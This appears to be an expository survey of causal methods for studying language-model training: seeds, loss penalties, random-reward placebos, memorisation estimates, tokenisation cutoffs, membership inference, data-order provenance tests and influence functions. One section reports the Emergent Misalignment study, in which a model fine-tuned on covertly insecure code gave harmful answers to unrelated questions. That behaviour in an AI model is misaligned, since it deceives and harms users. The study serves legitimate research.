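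Comparing seeds gave no evidence that the attention helps with grammar. Among the 25 finished MultiBERTs, models with more syntactic attention scored no higher on BLiMP. Chen and colleagues suggest elsewhere that the attention may only have to reach some threshold. If all 25 models had passed it, further differences in attention would not predict BLiMP scores, and comparing seeds would miss a cause that every run shared.

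To test for causation, they added a term to the loss:

$$L(x)=L_{\text{prediction}}(x)+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $D(x_i)$ contains the words that an automatic parser marks as grammatically dependent on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention from one word to the other in any head, summed over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. This is a soft intervention because the model still learns its attention from the text, while the extra term pushes syntactic attention up or down.

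After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each model.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

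Models trained with permanent suppression never showed the sudden rise in grammatical ability. They still did better than chance, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar. The 0.07 gap on BLiMP is about twice its standard error, which is modest evidence on its own, but the missing jump in the learning curves makes the case stronger.

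Promoting syntactic attention helped the models predict words early on but made them worse at it later, and it didn't improve their grammar. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy that relies more on the meaning of distant words. When syntactic attention was suppressed, a different sudden improvement in the loss began at around step 6,000, before syntactic attention would normally have appeared.

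Brief suppression seems to have given the models some of the benefit of both strategies. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty at step 3,000, syntactic attention developed earlier and more strongly than usual, and the loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower. When they removed it after the models had developed the other strategy, the usual jump in syntactic attention did not occur. Removing it partway through the transition to that strategy produced the worst models. The evidence that brief suppression helps is weaker than the evidence that permanent suppression harms, because they chose 3,000 steps for having the lowest test loss of the durations they tried. By step 300,000, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

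### Did the penalty affect only syntactic attention?

The penalty could be a fat-handed intervention. In "she builds ugly ___", "builds" and "ugly" are most of the evidence for the missing word, regardless of what the model knows about syntax. Discouraging attention to them might harm learning in general, including the learning of grammar.

The table gives some reason to doubt this. Promotion worsened both the loss and the GLUE score more than suppression did, yet the promoted models kept their normal BLiMP score. General damage therefore does not necessarily lower BLiMP, and something more specific to suppression probably caused the drop.

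Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may have acted on a structure closely associated with syntactic attention rather than on syntactic attention itself. They argue that they targeted the penalty as precisely as they could, and that grammatical ability always appeared after syntactic attention, even when they changed when the attention appeared. But the timing of a closely associated structure would have changed too. Grammatically linked words also tend to be near each other in a sentence, so the penalty may have discouraged the use of nearby words more generally. A control penalty of the same strength, applied to pairs of words that are just as close but have no grammatical link, would help separate these possibilities.

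### Necessity during learning and at test time

Before this experiment, the main causal evidence that BERT-like models need such specialised heads was that removing them from finished networks hurt performance more than removing other heads. Chen and colleagues consider this evidence weak, because a network may perform worse after losing a part even if it does not really rely on that part.

Suppose one head adds 3 to an internal value, and a later component learned to subtract 3 because the addition had become unhelpful. The two cancel, so a network with neither would give the same answers. If a researcher disables only the head, the value drops by 3 and the answers may change. The head then appears necessary, although it is vestigial. In a network trained without the head, there would be no addition for a later component to learn to cancel.

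Disabling parts of a finished network can also miss a structure that mattered only during learning. Class-selective neurons in image classifiers may be one such structure.

A model that cannot form its usual structure during training may learn a substitute, as the suppressed BERT models partly did. If the substitute works perfectly, the experiment shows that an ability can develop without the structure. Ordinary models may still use the structure, so finding out what a finished model uses requires intervening on that model.

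### Swapping the instruction data

When a model is trained in two stages, researchers can compare the stages' influence by combining different versions of each. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two collections of example instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three seeds for each pairing.

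For each of 32 biases, they compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, for instance, the second version first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%, and then asked for the allocation. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1. Each model's 32 scores formed a vector, and Itzhak and colleagues measured the distances between these vectors:

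| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Models with the same pretrained origin were more alike than models with the same instruction data. But the pretrained model explained only a small part of the variation, because models that shared it still differed almost as much as models that did not. The seed also made some difference, and a few biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another.

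Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining, but many of the biases were hardly visible before fine-tuning. In one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of valid arguments, T5 scored −0.03 before its original fine-tuning and 0.50 after it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Fine-tuning therefore had a large effect on this bias, but switching to the other collection usually did not reverse it, since most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based models stayed positive. Pretraining seems to have influenced how the models would respond to fine-tuning, rather than producing the biases on its own.

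OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, so an effect attributed to pretraining could come from any of these. Itzhak and colleagues also chose the pair because the two models' biases had gone in opposite directions, which made them more likely to find that the pretrained model has a large influence. They found the same pattern in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are closer in size and design and were not selected in this way. However, those versions came from many developers, who may have used different fine-tuning procedures. Pretraining one architecture on two bodies of text would be a cleaner test, but Itzhak and colleagues considered it too expensive.

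### Random rewards as a placebo

A drug trial gives some patients a placebo, a treatment that resembles the drug but lacks its active ingredient. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the supposed active ingredient is information about which answers are correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed it by replacing the reward and keeping the other settings of training fixed. The 29.1-point and 21.4-point gains for a Qwen model come from this experiment. The full comparison, on a set of 500 mathematics problems called MATH-500, was:

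| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

As a check, Shao and colleagues also set the chance of a reward to zero. Every gradient was then zero, and the model did not change.

Replacing random rewards with correct ones added 7.7 points, which is the gain from correct rewards beyond what random rewards already produce. Information about correctness might contribute more than 7.7 points by itself, because both kinds of reward may bring out the same existing ability, in which case either could produce part of the gain without the other. For OLMo and Llama models, random rewards did little or made performance worse.

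Random rewards may have improved Qwen's accuracy by making it write code more often. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote its reasoning as Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without, and training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. When they encouraged code directly, through prompts and through rewards, accuracy rose. This second intervention is better evidence that code helped than the correlation is, because the model might have used code more often on easier problems.

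Using code more often cannot explain the whole gain, however. If every answer used code but accuracy with and without code stayed the same, the score would rise from 49.4% to 60.9%, which is 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained. The rest must come from better accuracy within each kind of answer.

Shao and colleagues trace the increase to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far the probability of a token can move in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%. For a token with a probability of 90%, the cap would be 108%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops its increase. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the increases for rare tokens. Behaviour that was already common can then become more common, even though the rewards carry no information.

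Later work disputes how much clipping explains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more predictable, but that this alone is not enough to improve accuracy. It proposes that stronger models gain because they produce fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce wrong answers less often.

Contamination is another explanation. The model may have seen the test problems during pretraining, and the random rewards may have made it more likely to recall the answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment with newly generated calculations. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random and wrong rewards produced at most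 small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesises that training with such rewards switches Qwen from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that its training problems do not appear among Qwen's listed sources, but this does not answer the objection, because the suspected leak is in the test problems. Shao and colleagues had used the same training set. Their results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, fit the contamination account better. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

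But contamination cannot explain every case. Mao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards on synthetic problems in some runs with OLMo checkpoints. They also trained one checkpoint on prompts with random tokens in place of the questions. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems when the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, but no run scored above 23% when they removed it. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so the instruction probably drew out a way of answering that the random rewards could reinforce.

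Part of Qwen's gain may also come from a starting score that was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards*, a post on Graphcore's research blog, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If the scores after training stand, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5 points, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. The 7.7-point difference between the two gains does not depend on the starting score, which is a good reason to run a placebo even when the first measurement seems reliable. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families.

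### Controls for emergent misalignment

Control datasets serve the same purpose in fine-tuning as random rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

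"Emergent Misalignment" used three controls to investigate why fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misaligned on tasks unrelated to coding. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so practice at coding was not enough. The second control used the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This also prevented the effect, so the insecure code was not sufficient by itself. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved differently from the insecure-code model, so a general loss of the habit of refusing does not seem to explain the result.

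The second control is the most informative because it leaves the answers unchanged. A natural explanation for its result is that the model learns something from the assistant's apparent willingness to deceive the user. Another possible explanation is that the model needs smaller updates to learn the answers, because insecure code is easier to predict when the user has asked for it. Matching the size of the updates across the two datasets could separate these explanations. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced similar misalignment with bad medical advice, among other datasets, so the misalignment does not require training on code.

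### Effects that depend on earlier training

Most experiments that change pretraining are small because pretraining is expensive. The longest BERT runs that Chen and colleagues analysed covered about 39 billion tokens, and they stopped there because longer runs often became unstable. OLMo-2, which Mao and colleagues used in 2026, has seven billion weights and had been trained on 3.9 trillion tokens by the end of the main part of pretraining, about a hundred times as many. OLMo-2's developers had published checkpoints, so Mao and colleagues could work at this scale and pay only for the reinforcement learning they added to each one.

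The results show how much a treatment's effect can depend on earlier training. At early checkpoints, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked, but random ones still had little effect. At checkpoints from mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen, task-focused data, some runs with random rewards made large gains. An experimenter with only one of these checkpoints could have concluded, depending on which one, that reinforcement learning does nothing, that it needs correct rewards, or that it can work without them.

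One possible reason is that later checkpoints write better answers, which gives random rewards better material to reinforce. To test this, Mao and colleagues used a swap like that of Itzhak and colleagues. They collected answers from the last checkpoint of pretraining and from the first of mid-training, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets. Within each set, the two checkpoints learned from exactly the same answers and rewards. The average gains over 16 runs, in percentage points, were:

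| Source of the answers | Gain of the pretraining checkpoint | Gain of the mid-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set, so the quality of the answers cannot be the whole explanation. The source of the answers also mattered, making a difference of 9.2 points for the mid-training checkpoint and 2.3 for the other. The size of each factor's effect therefore depends on the other factor.

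The second row is more reliable than the first. In the first row, the mid-training checkpoint's average depends heavily on the run that gained 66.5 points, since the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. In the second row, the average gains are still about 2.3 and 11.7 points after leaving out each checkpoint's best run.

The two checkpoints are only five billion tokens apart, but mid-training also changed the data. To find out whether the new data made the difference, one could train the last pretraining checkpoint on another five billion tokens of the old data and then repeat the swap.

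## Randomness inside a single training run as an experiment

Extra training runs are expensive, but an ordinary run already contains a randomised experiment. Developers usually shuffle the training data, so each text's position in the run is random. They can also choose at random which texts to hold back for testing. At a checkpoint halfway through the run, the texts the model has trained on and those it hasn't are two random samples from the same collection. On average, texts in the two samples are equally long and equally hard to predict, and differ only in whether the model has trained on them.

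Shuffling the training data randomizes when the model sees each text, so an easy text is no more likely to come early than a difficult one. If, partway through training, the model predicts the texts it has seen more accurately than those it hasn't, and both samples are large, training on the seen texts probably caused the difference. Researchers need only the saved checkpoints and a record of the data order to make this comparison.

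### Memorisation as the effect of training on a text

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this comparison to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. Suppose a model trains on text $x$ at step $g$. Let $Y_c(x;g)$ be the text's log-likelihood at checkpoint $c$, meaning the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Let $Y_c(x;\infty)$ be the log-likelihood the text would have had at that checkpoint if the model had never trained on it. The counterfactual memorisation of $x$ is

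$$\tau_{x,c}=Y_c(x;g)-Y_c(x;\infty).$$

For a text in the training data, we can observe only the first of these potential outcomes, where the model trained on the text. The second, where it didn't, is hard to estimate for a single text, so Lesci and colleagues average over all the texts from the same step and use held-out texts to estimate the missing average.

Many researchers use a simpler criterion and count a text as memorised if the model can continue it word for word from its opening. Lesci and colleagues point out that this assumes the model could not continue the text without having trained on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage, but a model can continue a list of the months without having seen that particular copy.

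Earlier researchers estimated counterfactual memorisation by training many models, some with a text and some without it, which gives the recipe effect for that text. Lesci and colleagues' method gives a run effect instead, but only as an average over a group of texts.

### Difference-in-differences

The simplest estimate compares the two groups at one checkpoint. If $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-likelihood of the texts from step $g$ and $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ that of the held-out texts, the difference estimator is

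$$\hat\tau=\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_c(\infty).$$

This works if the held-out texts are a random sample from the same collection, but they may not be. For example, some developers remove duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out set, or deliberately hold out harder texts.

Difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics, also uses each group's score from just before step $g$:

$$\hat\tau=\big[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

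Here is an invented example, with log-likelihoods per token:

| | Just before step $g$ | At checkpoint $c$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from step $g$ | −3.0 | −2.4 | 0.6 |
| Held-out texts | −3.0 | −2.7 | 0.3 |

The model improved by 0.6 at predicting the trained texts, but it also improved by 0.3 on texts it never saw, because it was learning about language in general. The effect of training on the texts is the remaining 0.3, which makes each token about 1.35 times as probable. The simple difference, $-2.4-(-2.7)$, is also 0.3 here. If the held-out texts were harder and went from −3.2 to −2.9, the simple difference would be 0.5, but difference-in-differences would still give 0.3.

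The method relies on two assumptions. The first is parallel trends: if the model had not trained on the texts from step $g$, its performance on them would have improved as much as its performance on the held-out texts did. Shuffling makes this true on average if both groups come from the same collection. The assumption could fail if the held-out set were mostly computer code and the model were improving faster at code than at prose.

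The second assumption, no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect before it happens. A gradient step cannot change earlier weights, so the checkpoint before step $g$ shows how well the model predicts those texts without having trained on them. The method needs more than this temporal order, because comparing only before and after would mean attributing the whole 0.6 to the texts.

Duplicates in the training data can cause the same problem as a violation of the no-anticipation assumption. If the model has already read another copy of the text, the score from before step $g$ includes some memorisation, so the estimate will usually be too low. Lesci and colleagues used models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

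Difference-in-differences can also be more precise. Some texts are much easier to predict than others, and subtracting a text's own earlier score removes most of this variation. If the scores before and after have a correlation of $\rho$, and all scores have the same variance, the variance of the estimate is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the simple difference, or one fifth when $\rho = 0.9$.

### Memorisation in Pythia

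Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, whose developers had published the checkpoints and data order. They scored 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 checkpoints. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they treated all the texts a model trained on between consecutive checkpoints as one group and sampled about 100 texts from each.

Larger models memorised more and retained what they memorised for longer. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorisation. The pattern over training was similar across sizes, so results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted memorisation in the 12-billion-parameter one well.

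The immediate effect of training on a text was largest early in the run, when the learning rate (the size of the steps) was high. But by the end of the first pass through the data, the model had memorised the most recent texts best, and for many earlier groups of texts the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large early steps store new information strongly but also overwrite earlier information, while small late steps leave more of it intact. Pythia's developers had found no effect of a text's position on memorisation, and Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistics.

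Later evidence supports the advantage of recent texts. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on data with inserted texts, such as book passages, made-up biographies and test questions. In some of the one-billion-parameter runs, they varied when the texts were inserted. By the end of training, the model showed no measurable memorisation of texts inserted only in the first quarter. It memorised texts inserted only in the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. The first-quarter and last-quarter schedules packed the copies equally closely, so density cannot explain the difference between them. The larger models also needed fewer copies to memorise a text, as the Pythia results would suggest.

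Each group in the Pythia experiment contained only about 100 texts, so a non-significant effect does not show that the model had forgotten them completely. With a much larger sample, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found traces of the first pass's data order in an OLMo model that had since trained on another 544 billion tokens. Early texts can therefore leave effects too weak to detect in a few hundred examples.

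### A cutoff in the vocabulary

An arbitrary rule can sometimes take the place of chance. A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "hello", the model reads the word as one token; otherwise, it may read "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much including a string in the vocabulary changes the probability a trained model gives to that string's letters.

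A model trains with only one vocabulary, so researchers can observe only one side of this comparison. Comparing words inside the vocabulary with words outside it would be misleading, because tokenisers select common strings, which models predict better anyway. But the usual algorithms build the vocabulary one token at a time and stop at a size the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000. Researchers can run the algorithm past that point to see which strings it would have added next. The candidates ranked 31,990th and 32,010th are about equally common, but only the first is in the vocabulary.

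A regression discontinuity design compares cases just on either side of such a cutoff. Let $r_v$ be the rank of string $v$, let $W_v$ be 1 if the string is in the vocabulary and 0 if not, and let $Y_v$ be the average log-probability the model gives to its letters. Lesci and colleagues fitted

$$Y_v=a+b\,r_v+\psi W_v+\text{noise}$$

to strings in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. The slope $b$ accounts for the gradual change in predictability with rank, and $\psi$ is the jump at the cutoff. The jump is the effect of inclusion if nothing else changes abruptly there. This is the continuity assumption, and it is plausible because the developer chooses a round number without looking at which strings fall on either side.

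In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 just outside it. This difference of 2.88 makes a string more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimates were unstable for windows of fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side of the vocabulary cutoff.

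In the small model, the jump shrank sharply over the first 2,000 steps but then grew slowly for the rest of training. An ideal model would show no jump, since the probability of "hello" should not depend on how a program divides it, so we might expect the jump to shrink as a model improves.

The estimate applies only to strings near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues think it may extend further, because the log-probabilities hardly changed with rank inside the window. But they also found a smaller effect for an 8,000-token vocabulary, where the cutoff falls among more common strings. The result for a 32,000-token vocabulary may therefore overstate the effect of removing a very common word's token.

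### Membership inference and the date problem

Membership inference tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text, which is the reverse of estimating the effect of a text it is known to have trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied this as a threat to privacy. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between records it trained on and other records. In their tests, which included hospital records, this method could identify people whose records were used to train classifiers built with commercial services. Authors and publishers now want similar tests to show that a company trained a language model on their work.

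A low loss on a text is the usual evidence that a model trained on it, but the loss may also be low because the text is easy to predict. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the loss would have been without training on the text, which is the same missing term as in counterfactual memorisation.

Some early successes with language models came from estimating this term badly. One benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training data ended as the seen texts, and later articles as the unseen ones. A model may predict an article about a 2023 referendum less well simply because its training data contained no information about the referendum. An article's date is then a common cause, affecting both whether the article could be in the training data and how well the model predicts it.

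*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and known training data. The attacks performed poorly, and Duan and colleagues concluded that apparent successes elsewhere came from differences in date between the texts a model had trained on and those it had not. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion about Min-K% Prob, a well-known attack based on a text's least probable tokens, which had distinguished older texts from newer ones rather than detecting whether the model had trained on them.

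### Can membership inference prove training on a text?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better benchmarks alone would not fix the problem. To persuade a court, a writer has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring that rate directly would require training the model again many times without the text. An outsider has neither the training data nor the money to do this, so researchers have tried several substitutes.

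The first is to run the test on texts too recent for the model to have seen. Apart from the date problem, this measures the wrong probability. Suppose half of all training runs without the author's text would, by luck, produce a model that predicts it well, but no run would produce one that predicts the newer texts well. Testing on the newer texts would give a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for the author's text is 50%.

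A second substitute is to compare texts from just before and just after the training data's cutoff date. This removes most of the difference in date, but it can only test texts from around that time. The developer may also have collected a website's contents much earlier, in which case the model trained on neither group of texts from that site.

Maini and colleagues proposed a third, comparing a published text with the author's unreleased drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could equally have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". A model trained on none of the books would still find "Harry Potter" more probable than "Leo Osborne", because of the reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. The random choice of name therefore affects the model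 by a route other than training on the book, which violates the second of Woodward's conditions for an intervention.

Attacks can still provide some information. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models to estimate how the loss on a text varies when the text is in the training data and when it isn't. Their attack did better than chance on models with up to a billion parameters, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen seen text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that attacks succeed when they combine evidence from many documents. Neither result resolves the objection about proof.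 Hayes and colleagues could train reference models because they controlled the data, and combining documents makes a test more sensitive but doesn't make the unseen documents a fair comparison.

### Randomly inserted texts

An author can create a fair comparison in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string, called a canary, in the code of a web page. The author draws it from a large set $\mathcal X$ of possible strings and later ranks the whole set by the model's loss. If the hidden string is among the $k$ strings with the lowest loss, the author concludes that the model trained on it. The false positive rate is then at most

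$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}.$$

For any model, at most $k$ strings can be in the top $k$. If the choice of string had no influence on the model, the chance that the drawn string is one of them is at most $k/|\mathcal X|$, whatever the model and its training data were. With 1,000 possible strings, the drawn string would then rank in the top ten at most 1% of the time. The author doesn't need retrained models or any knowledge of the training data.

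The bound depends on nobody writing about the string, which is safe to assume if only web crawlers read it. But if another site copied the whole page, the developer might have taken the string from there. Canaries also can't help with texts that are already public, though Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim extracts as sound evidence in some of those cases.

Hubble uses random insertion on a larger scale. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each extra text to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. The texts with no copies come from the same sources as the others, so neither date nor style gives away which ones the model has seen. For the eight-billion-parameter model that trained on 500 billion tokens, an attack based on loss had these AUCs:

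| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a fair comparison, the attack was almost perfect for texts that appeared 64 times and barely better than guessing for texts that appeared once. This is compatible with the memorisation that Lesci and colleagues found after a single pass through the data, because training on a text once can raise its log-likelihood by an amount that is clear when averaged over many texts but small compared with the differences between texts.

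### Tests based on data order

Shuffling gives every training text a random position in the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues use these positions to test whether one model derives from another. Suppose a developer suspects that a company's chatbot is a fine-tuned copy of her model. She measures the probability the chatbot assigns to each of her training texts, then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the texts' positions in her run. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts they were trained on more recently, so a copy should show a positive correlation. If the chatbot is unrelated to her run, its probabilities are independent of the order of the texts, and every order was equally likely. She can therefore calculate the exact probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one she found by chance.

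The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. For a correlation of $\rho$ over $n$ texts, the test statistic is

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.01 could easily arise by chance across 10,000 texts ($t\approx1$), but not across a million ($t\approx10$). Subtracting an unrelated model's scores, which adjusts for some texts being easier than others, cut the number of texts needed by about a factor of ten. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and for all but six, the probability of getting such a strong correlation by chance was about $10^{-8}$ or less.

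The data order doesn't affect what anyone outside the run writes, so the test avoids the Harry Potter problem. It can also distinguish copying a model from training on the same texts. Two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models trained on much the same texts in independent orders, and the probabilities from one showed almost no correlation with the other's data order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model often used to study training, was actually trained on data that still contained duplicates. If so, any analysis that relied on the documented data order for that model assigned its texts to the wrong training steps.

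This test needs a record of the order of the training data. Developers have that record, but authors usually do not. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who will not publish all their data could release the order for part of it, such as Wikipedia.

### Effects that seen and unseen texts share

Comparisons between texts within one run measure seen and unseen texts on the same model, so anything that training did to both groups cancels out. In the invented example, difference-in-differences removed an improvement of 0.3 as general progress. Training caused that improvement too, and some of it may have come from the texts whose effect we were measuring. If a batch of French novels taught the model French, its predictions would improve on all French texts, but the method would count only the extra improvement on those novels.

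Some questions have no unseen group. If thousands of texts mention that Paris is the capital of France, holding one back doesn't show how the model learned the fact. A habit such as using goblins in metaphors does not belong to any one text, so there is no text to compare. There is also no unseen group for anything that applies to the whole run, including its data mixture and training objective.

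Shared effects can also distort the comparison. Suppose a model would score 60% on a set of test questions if none of them were in its training data. After training on half of them, it scores 70% on that half and 58% on the rest. Training on the questions raised their score by 10 points, but the gap within the run is 12 because training also lowered the score on the others by 2. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect in Hubble with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Inserting some of its questions into the training data made the model worse at the questions they had left out. They could detect this only because they had also trained models without any of the inserted texts.

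## Estimating the effect of data and stages without retraining

Comparing seen and unseen texts within one run misses any effect that training had on both. Retraining without a text captures those shared effects too, but a pretraining collection can hold hundreds of millions of texts, and each would need its own training run. So researchers have looked for ways to estimate the effect of removing a text without retraining.

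Suppose each training example $i$ has an importance $w_i$, a number that multiplies its loss during training. An importance of 1 leaves training as it was, and 0 removes the example. Let $f(w)$ be a measurement of the resulting model, such as its loss on a test question. The effect of example $i$ is how much $f$ changes when $w_i$ goes from 1 to 0 and every other importance stays at 1.

Many methods calculate only the slope of $f$ at $w_i=1$. If lowering an example's importance by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.002, they predict that removing the example would raise the loss by 0.2. This works well if $f$ is close to a straight line between 0 and 1.

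### Influence functions

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them into machine learning in 2017. The derivation starts from a model whose weights $\theta^*$ minimise the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. At the minimum, the gradient of $J$ is zero. If we now subtract a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the loss on example $z$, the minimum moves to a nearby point $\theta(\epsilon)$, where

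$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0 .$$

Close to the old minimum, $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))$ is approximately $H(\theta(\epsilon)-\theta^*)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how curved the loss is in each direction. Each example makes up $1/N$ of the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=1/N$, and

$$\theta_{-z}-\theta^*\approx\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

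Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test question $q$ gives the predicted change in that loss:

$$L(q,\theta_{-z})-L(q,\theta^*)\approx\frac1N\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive value means the model would do worse on $q$ without $z$. Directions in which the loss is nearly flat get more weight, because a small change to the loss can move the minimum a long way along them.

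A simple example is a model with one parameter, $\theta$, fitted to ten numbers by minimising the average of half the squared distance to each. The best $\theta$ is their mean, say 5, and $H$ is 1. If one of the numbers is 14, the formula predicts that removing it changes the mean to $5+(5-14)/10=4.1$. The true mean of the other nine is 4.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original formula performs poorly on them in practice. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources:

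- **Starting point.** The formula describes a small move from the finished weights, but retraining starts from the initial weights and may end at a different minimum.
- **Damping.** To make $H$ invertible, researchers add a constant to its diagonal, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the finished weights.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, continuing without $z$ changes the weights partly because the model trains for longer.
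- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Approximate inversion.** The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers can only approximate the effect of its inverse.

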